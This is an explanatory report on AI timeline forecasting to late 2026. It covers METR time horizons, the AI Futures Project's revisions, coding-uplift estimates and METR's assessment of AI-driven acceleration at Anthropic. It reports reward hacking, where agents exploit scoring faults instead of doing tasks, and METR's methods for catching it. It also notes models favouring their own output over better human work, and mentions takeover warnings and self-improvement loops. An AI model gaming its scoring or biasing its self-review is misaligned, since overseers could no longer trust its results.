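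Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from a little over five for Opus 4.5 less than three months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that her January forecast, a longest horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, already looked too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was about the central estimate for Opus 4.5. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

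### From a horizon to a date

Suppose an AI could do the work of a software engineer once its 50% horizon reached 2,000 hours, about a working year. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the horizon would have to grow 167-fold, which takes 7.4 doublings. It would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, and in mid-2030 if it doubled every seven. The table gives dates under other assumptions, with the same starting point.

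| Requirement | First doubling takes 4 months | First doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One year of work, 50% success | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Three years of work, 50% success | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| One year of work, 80% success | Spring 2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| One year, 50%, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Late 2027 | Spring 2029 |
| Three years, 50%, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | Early 2028 | August 2029 |

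The 80% row assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% one. The wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6 shifts the mid-2028 date by less than a year either way. Starting from 66 hours instead of 12 moves it to autumn 2027, and starting from 5.3 hours moves it to the end of 2028.

Tripling the requirement adds six months to the forecast at the faster rate, because it adds only 1.6 doublings. Changing the speed of the doublings, or assuming that they get quicker, makes a much larger difference. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of four months, the horizon becomes infinite in June 2029.

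### AI 2027 and its curve

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI overtake human programmers in early 2027. One of the two methods behind its dates extrapolated METR's trend. The forecasters chose a horizon at which AI could replace a company's programmers, then simulated when the trend would reach it, drawing the uncertain inputs from ranges. In many of the simulations, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. The other method estimated when AI would master METR's research engineering tests, then added time for the differences between those tests and the job, such as large codebases and goals that no program can check.

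Two months later the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the curves. The most damaging point was that a curve of this kind reaches infinity by a date that barely depends on the starting horizon, which forecasters had measured with great care. Under the table's assumptions, a model with a 12-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2027, while a model with a one-second horizon would reach it in February 2029, only 15 months later. titotal also found that the curve fitted the earlier data badly.

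Lifland accepted several of the criticisms but still argued that the trend should bend upwards, because an AI that can do everything a person can has no longest task. Its horizon is infinite, so any trend that leads to it must at some point rise faster than an exponential. This is a fair argument for a bend, but not for a bend in the next two years. METR found that a plain exponential fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity. But *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a later statistical reanalysis, concludes that the measurements are not enough to tell the rival curves apart. Assuming a plain exponential, it estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1.

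### How the AI Futures Model uses the horizon

The model that the group released in December 2025 uses the horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then projects when a company will have that much. It does not extrapolate the horizon trend directly over time.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. If the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate in Epoch AI's data, each doubling of the horizon takes about 2.2 times as much effective compute as the one before. An 80% horizon of one year is 9.7 doublings away from Opus 4.6, so it needs roughly 2,100 times as much effective compute as Opus 4.6. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, that horizon arrives in spring 2029, as in the table. If money or chips ran short and growth fell to fivefold a year, the date would slip to late 2030. If AI began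 to speed up the search for better algorithms, the date would be earlier. The model includes both possibilities, along with the chance that later doublings need less extra compute than earlier ones.

The December dates were three to five years later than April's, mostly because the modelling had improved. It would therefore be a mistake to count that shift as further evidence of slow progress, on top of the bad news of 2025, such as GPT-5.

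In April 2026 the dates moved back the other way. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project gave four reasons:

- It switched to METR's revised measurements.
- It added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.
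- Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needs from three years to one.

The first two reasons contributed to the third, so the four are not separate pieces of evidence. If the doubling time stays constant from Opus 4.6 onward, lowering the requirement brings Kokotajlo's date forward by about nine months, and the faster doubling brings it forward by about 15 months. The total is more than the year and a half by which the median moved, presumably because his model already assumed that later doublings get easier. Even so, more than a third of the change would come from the lower requirement, which Kokotajlo based on his impression of Opus 4.6 rather than on a measurement.

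The group also had evidence from outside METR's tests. Nine months after its release, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning revenue at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting automated research sooner than the group did. The group gave these predictions little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies had expected it early, that would have been good evidence for later dates.

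### Coding speed-up as a new anchor

By August 2026 the forecasters were openly dissatisfied with the horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls its weaknesses "huge". It says that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that disagreement about the curve leads to vastly different dates. The update adds two other ways to set the requirement for an Automated Coder, one based on AI companies' revenue and another, which the group prefers, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

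The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed due to AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

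| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | September 2027 |
| Extra speed doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Required uplift is 32 | September 2028 |

The required uplift, which corresponds to the vaguest input of the horizon method, now has little effect on the forecast. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast date by less than four months. The present uplift matters more, and estimates of it vary widely. A METR study published in February 2026 put it between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April gave an average estimate of 4.

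Kokotajlo's growth rate also relies on those employees' answers. The speedup they reported rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months, so the extra speed rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. He lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because the latest model was above Anthropic's usual trend, then to five months in deference to colleagues. He reasoned that a constant tendency to exaggerate would not distort the growth rate much. But people may exaggerate more as they use the tools for more of their work. In a METR experiment in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools and still believed the tools had made them faster.

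All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign. This agreement is less encouraging than it would be from three independent forecasts, because each method only sets the requirement, and all three use the same projection of effective compute to turn it into a date. An error in that projection would affect all three dates.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
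|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three built the model together and saw the same evidence, yet their 90% dates are up to 40 years apart. They disagree mainly about how likely it is that something unexpected will delay an Automated Coder, and hardly at all about how soon one could arrive. The group also judged that events were happening 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in April.

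### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

Critics of the forecasts have mostly challenged the measurements behind them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the premise flawed. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he objected to measuring a problem's difficulty by how long a person needs to solve it, and then rating AI by the human times for problems it solves with 50% success. He added that METR's publicity had left out the cautions in the technical paper.

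Human time works fairly well as a measure of difficulty for software tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about four-fifths of the variation in how often models succeeded. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which reanalysed METR's public data, also finds that human time is a good guide to difficulty overall, but with a notable kink for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. A doubling in that range may therefore not represent the same amount of progress as a doubling from one day to two. This complicates forecasts that extend the trend to year-long tasks, since METR has no tasks of that length.

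Marcus has a stronger case about what the tasks leave out, since they come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In later work METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different levels, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several powers of ten. In Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, Steve Newman made the related point that readers had misread the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. He argues that it provides little evidence about AGI except against the most aggressive forecasts. The study's own extrapolation supports him, since it has AI reaching a 50% horizon of one month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, and only for software tasks.

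One argument in the discussion of Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) is that an agent that succeeds half the time is very valuable to a researcher who checks the output and throws away the failures, but useless to a company that sends the output straight to customers. An Automated Coder would fall between these two cases, because software companies can test code before they release it. This is one reason the AI Futures Project uses the 80% horizon.

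*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates that even the published 80% horizons are too long by a factor of about ten. METR's curve ignores how much difficulty varies among tasks that take people equally long, and the unusually hard tasks lower the overall success rate by more than the unusually easy ones raise it. The reanalysis finds that correcting for this changes the forecast dates by no more than about a year. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, and if it applies to every model alike, the trend line moves down without changing its slope.

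The same issue arises with the human testers. In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Witkin complained that METR had relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR accepts that its times probably overstate how long an expert who already knows the project would need, since its testers came to each task without any background. METR also tested agents on its own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on this work as the software's maintainers, and the agents' success matched predictions based on the contractors' times. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire.

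### Messy tasks, long tasks and cheating

A gap in performance between METR's tasks and real work does little harm to a forecast, but a difference in the rate of improvement would do much more. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half and argues that this should have been the headline result. Kwa and colleagues also found that success on the messier tasks, though lower, had been rising at a similar rate, with no sign of a plateau. Rates of improvement are the right thing to compare for a forecast, but even METR's messy tasks had to be ones that a program could mark, so the comparison leaves out the work where slower progress would be most likely.

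METR has since tried to include such work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents new evaluations and reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the results from a report in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially on a collection that now included much longer tasks. In one test of judgement, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks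 to remain difficult to establish, so this evidence can't yet establish a slower trend to replace the old one.

The longest tasks are hard to measure because timing people on them takes so much work. In its January revision, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. Timing two specialists on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined. By the time the results were in, those tasks might also be too easy to measure the latest models.

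Agents also sometimes pass a test by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for such runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious ones before it changes a score. Because there are few long tasks, these decisions can greatly affect the horizons measured for the strongest models. Counting a hacked run as a success makes the horizon too long, but counting it as a failure may make it too short, because the agent might have been able to complete the task legitimately.

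### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Records of real work inside AI companies, which became public in the autumn of 2026, gave critics better evidence. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, uses them to argue that the charts of task length are badly misleading about AI research, the work that matters most for a fast takeoff. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because Naam allowed for ambiguous requests and broken tools. METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was already four hours early that year. Extrapolating METR's trend from benchmark scores gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

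Much of that gap is the difference between how long a task takes a newcomer and how long it takes an expert. Naam accepts that this difference could be as much as tenfold, which would leave a gap of three- to fourfold, or seven to eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. His more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

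The company's own figures make the picture less clear. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' estimated success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's logistic curve to those two points for each month gives these rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
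| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely rose. Agents got much better at long tasks but still failed a persistent share of short ones. Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, and researchers may have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress. But if the pattern is real, Naam and the forecasters he criticises could both be reading the data correctly, at different success rates. The success rate an Automated Coder needs would then matter a great deal, and Kokotajlo's requirement uses 80%, where the horizon is hardly rising.

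Success also depended on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A single time horizon averages over these differences. A company could not dismiss its engineers, because it would still need them for the kind of work agents do worst.

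### Freelance projects and Epoch AI's own work

Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly, unlike the flat line at OpenAI. Mazeika and colleagues introduced this test in October 2025 to measure how often an agent completes a real paid freelance project at least as well as a human professional did. The best agent then managed 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The odds of an acceptable result from the best agent therefore rose 27-fold in 13 months. If success on these projects depends on length as it does on METR's tasks, that rise is equivalent to the time horizon doubling every two to two and a half months. This conversion is speculative, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that progress is confined to tasks that a program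 can mark.

Freelance projects do resemble METR's tasks in another way, since the client has to explain the job in writing to someone who knows nothing about the business. Epoch AI instead tested models on work it would normally give its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published the same month, reports that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

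The average score was 82% even though no task was up to standard, which again reflects the harsh scoring rule. A modest improvement could turn many of those near misses into passes. The kinds of mistake are less reassuring. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with that bias can't rely on its own review to catch its errors, and longer tasks without a human in charge would normally depend on that review.

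## The November 2026 report on faster AI progress at Anthropic

Agents that make such mistakes can still speed up the people who check their work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, mainly because of its own AI. METR published the assessment on 5 November, and within a week the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to much earlier dates.

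### Signs of acceleration earlier in the year

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures of AI capability. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, best fitted three of the measures taken together, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as steeply. The fourth measure, based on results from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI could not give an exact growth rate because several other curves fitted the individual measures about as well. The acceleration dates from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. METR's comparison period already includes the first year of these models, so the speed-up METR found was largely in addition to this earlier one.

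The companies' revenue was harder to interpret. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first part of 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The total would grow faster as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company's growth sped up.

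Claude Mythos Preview was a clearer sign of faster progress. Anthropic had fitted a line to the capability scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, which put the model five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7 was back within about a point of the line. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the Mythos gains and attributed the gains to human research, so the jump was not yet evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

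Anthropic's staff estimated that April that AI made them about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if this were true, since it would put overall progress close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a warning threshold. He did not believe it, and roughly guessed that AI helped as much as if the staff worked 1.55 times as fast. He thought well-informed employees would also give a figure nearer 1.5 than 4. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year.

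### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The staff held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents and the company's own analyses of the speed-up. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

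METR then sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

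A forecaster therefore has to take much of METR's case on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and notes that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for access. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to want its progress to look fast.

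On the other hand, METR was willing to contradict Anthropic, its host. In August Anthropic had said in the public version of a document that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

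### The index and its slope

Most of the evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR plotted the scores over time, including those of three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

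Other analyses of the scores produce different estimates. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR's overall estimate also considers the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier trend |
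|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 documentation | 1.7 |
| METR, from the index | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 (1.3–3) |

dprkay's version matters because a single jump, such as one from training a larger model, need not happen again. With only the released models, a reader could explain the whole acceleration as a jump at Mythos. The unreleased models rule that out, but a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fits the scores well. That would still be a substantial acceleration.

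METR offers two explanations for the figure of 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam attributes much of the company's acceleration to catching up with the frontier. If he is right, the industry's best models, which forecasts depend on, have been improving at less than double their old rate.

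The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a model's 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch index. The horizon would then double every four months at 15 points a year, and every two months at 29. Yet in OpenAI's records of real research work, the 80% horizon hardly rose between March and October 2026. Those records concern another company's agents, but they show that benchmark scores can improve much more than reliability in real work. METR lists the focus on checkable tasks among the reasons its estimate might be too high. Its reasons the estimate might be too low include signs that AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

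Scores that Kaplan published in December show no slowdown. Anthropic's internal model from November scored 10.5 points higher than one from August, compared with the gain of about seven points expected at a rate of 29 points a year. Two models are too few to establish a new trend.

### Why it matters that compute was not the cause

Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the company's progress to speed up. The extra progress must therefore have come from better methods.

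In Epoch AI's data, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, because training compute grows 3.6-fold and better algorithms multiply that by about 3. If Anthropic matched these averages before October 2025, and if index points measure the logarithm of effective compute, then doubling the pace means that effective compute grows by 10.7², or about 115-fold, a year. If training compute still grows only 3.6-fold, better algorithms must multiply that by about 32.

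At the doubled rate, effective compute would reach the centre of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor around the start of 2029 instead of in early 2031. If a chip shortage cut growth in training compute to 2.5-fold a year, the 2031 date would move about nine months later and the 2029 date only two months later.

This weakens a common argument for long timelines, that progress must slow once companies can no longer afford to increase their compute so quickly. It does not refute the argument, because researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

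### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and everything else a factor of about 1.15.

The guess applies only to October 2026. METR thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the faster pace must have continued while its main cause changed. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains this by arguing that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not have sustained it for so long. That is plausible, but a company can have several breakthroughs in a row, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain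 much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute does not rule this out, because money also buys staff and experiments.

Doubling the pace of progress would require AI to make the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is now at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

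Algorithms are only one of the two sources of progress, so to double the total they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (The calculation above gives 3.2.) Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, because METR's estimates are uncertain. She then assumes that research depends equally on labour and on compute for experiments:

rate of research = √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute grows no faster than before, the labour must be worth the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires labour worth four to nine times as much. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so Cotra thinks the researchers may need to be about ten times as fast after months at the new pace. A tenfold uplift would more than satisfy the condition Greenblatt set in April.

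Cotra notes that this agrees well with the staff's own estimates, which averaged about 12 for the best internal model. The agreement adds little, since the estimates came from informal Slack polls. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not translate directly into a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had objected to an earlier Anthropic survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

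Counts of code are more objective but equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

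### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

In her post, Cotra extrapolates the acceleration to superintelligence within a year, though she calls this naive. The extrapolation requires a feedback loop in which better models speed up research, which produces better models sooner. Naam argues that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

The disagreement is about how quickly discoveries get harder and how quickly AI's help grows. Suppose, for illustration, that before AI helped, a company had to triple its research effort every year to keep progress steady, and did so by hiring people and buying computers. At twice the pace, discoveries get harder twice as quickly, so the effort must grow ninefold a year. Hiring and computers still supply only a factor of three, so AI must supply another factor of three. Under Cotra's square-root formula, the speed-up of the researchers must therefore grow ninefold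 a year to keep progress at the doubled pace. Progress accelerates further if the speed-up grows faster than that, and falls back towards the old rate if it grows more slowly.

Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4x in April and 12x in October, which is ninefold growth a year. In this example, the loop would be exactly strong enough to keep the pace steady. The pace would keep increasing if discoveries were slightly easier to make, or keep falling if the polls slightly exaggerated the growth. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to tell which is true. METR also reports that Anthropic's models mostly assist researchers and do not yet make the main contributions on their own, though it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

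### The revisions of November

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November. They calculated that a factor of 1.7 from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August they had thought that events were running behind the scenario. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. Lifland's median is now in 2027, and he and his colleagues all expect the milestone that year, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development much.

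The August method for forecasting an Automated Coder shows why METR's findings could have such an effect. Kokotajlo assumed that AI made engineers twice as fast when he forecast a date of May 2028. If AI now makes them 10 times as fast, as Cotra suggests it does for researchers, the extra speed only has to grow from 9 to 19. That would take little more than one of his five-month doublings, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2027. However, Cotra's figure is for research rather than coding, and Cotra inferred it from METR's.

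Lifland's revision implies that he treated the new evidence as very strong. If he spread the probability evenly between his August dates for the Automated Coder (10% by June 2027, 50% by January 2030), he gave it about an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone, so its chance was no higher. A median in 2027 means at least 50% by the end of that year, so his odds rose more than fourfold. By Bayes' rule, that change is justified only if the new evidence was over four times as likely if the milestone arrives by the end of 2027 as if it comes later. That may be right if AI usually speeds up research this much only shortly before it takes research over. But *AI 2027* based the timing between that speedup and AI taking over research on the group's own assumptions, so being ahead of the scenario is not independent evidence for that timing.

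Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, gave three days of talks that month. According to thezvi, he said that very rapid progress was close and that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause. Speaking for himself, he said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months the world would face a disaster killing very large numbers of people or the overthrow of a government. Mother Jones describes this as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom expect the worst dangers in a few years, not months. Christiano was forecasting harm, which could come before or after AI automates research, so his dates can't be compared directly with Lifland's.

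thezvi, whose real name is Zvi Mowshowitz, put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised though not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The blogger made only minor changes in response to METR, having already made larger ones, and asked what others had expected a report from inside Anthropic to say. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of acceleration for months.

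The criticism is fair to anyone who read those statements and ignored them, but less fair to forecasters who discounted them because the companies had an interest in making them. For those forecasters, confirmation by an outside group with access to the data is new evidence, and it is stronger because METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI Futures Project had given little weight to the predictions of AI company employees in April, so it had more updating to do in November than thezvi did.

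## How surveys and forecasting platforms moved

The people who revised their forecasts in November 2026 follow AI research closely and publish their reasons. Governments and newspapers more often quote larger groups, whose members usually give a date without explaining it. Surveys of researchers, the platform Metaculus and a standing panel of experts show how these groups changed their dates. Some of their shorter-term predictions can also now be checked against what happened.

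### Four surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run the same survey four times. Alexander recalls in *Through a Glass Darkly* that 352 researchers answered in 2016. The first two rounds went to recent authors at two machine learning conferences. In 2023 the organisers added four publication venues and invited about 20,000 people. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, they kept the invitation vague, paid respondents, and heard back from 15%. Results from the fourth round, in December 2024, were not published until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives its response rate as 10%.

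The organisers asked some respondents about HLMI, which concerns tasks, and others about full automation, which concerns occupations. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | New since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | – |
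| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | Scaling laws, GPT-3, Chinchilla |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | o1 |

The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The larger sample doesn't explain the jump, because Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions. The date had moved by only one year in the previous six, so the findings that changed Irpan's and Gwern's minds in 2020 had left the average researcher's date almost unchanged. Researchers had still taken some account of progress, because if they had given HLMI the same chance in every future year, six years without it should have pushed their median from 2061 to 2067.

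Researchers' dates for particular abilities changed much less. Across 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Near-term dates have less room to move earlier, but this smaller change suggests that researchers mainly changed their minds about what would come after those tasks.

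Respondents have always expected the full automation of occupations much later than the automation of tasks, by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the gap does not come from asking different kinds of people. This gap makes any single headline date hard to defend. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines*, pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The usual headline from the 2023 survey, based on tasks alone, is a 50% chance by 2047.

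Any bias in the sample probably makes the forecast dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI sooner than those who studied in North America, but they were 84% as likely as the average researcher to respond in 2023. The organisers also suspect the survey under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it samples from.

In October 2026 the news site Cybernews conducted a smaller, more recent online poll of 103 researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five, while 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Because these shares add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must have thought both that AGI was here or less than about five years away and that it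 needed a breakthrough. Researchers can therefore doubt that current methods suffice and still expect AGI soon. However, the poll defines AGI more loosely than HLMI, and its sample is too small to compare with Grace's thousands of respondents.

### Metaculus and its model car

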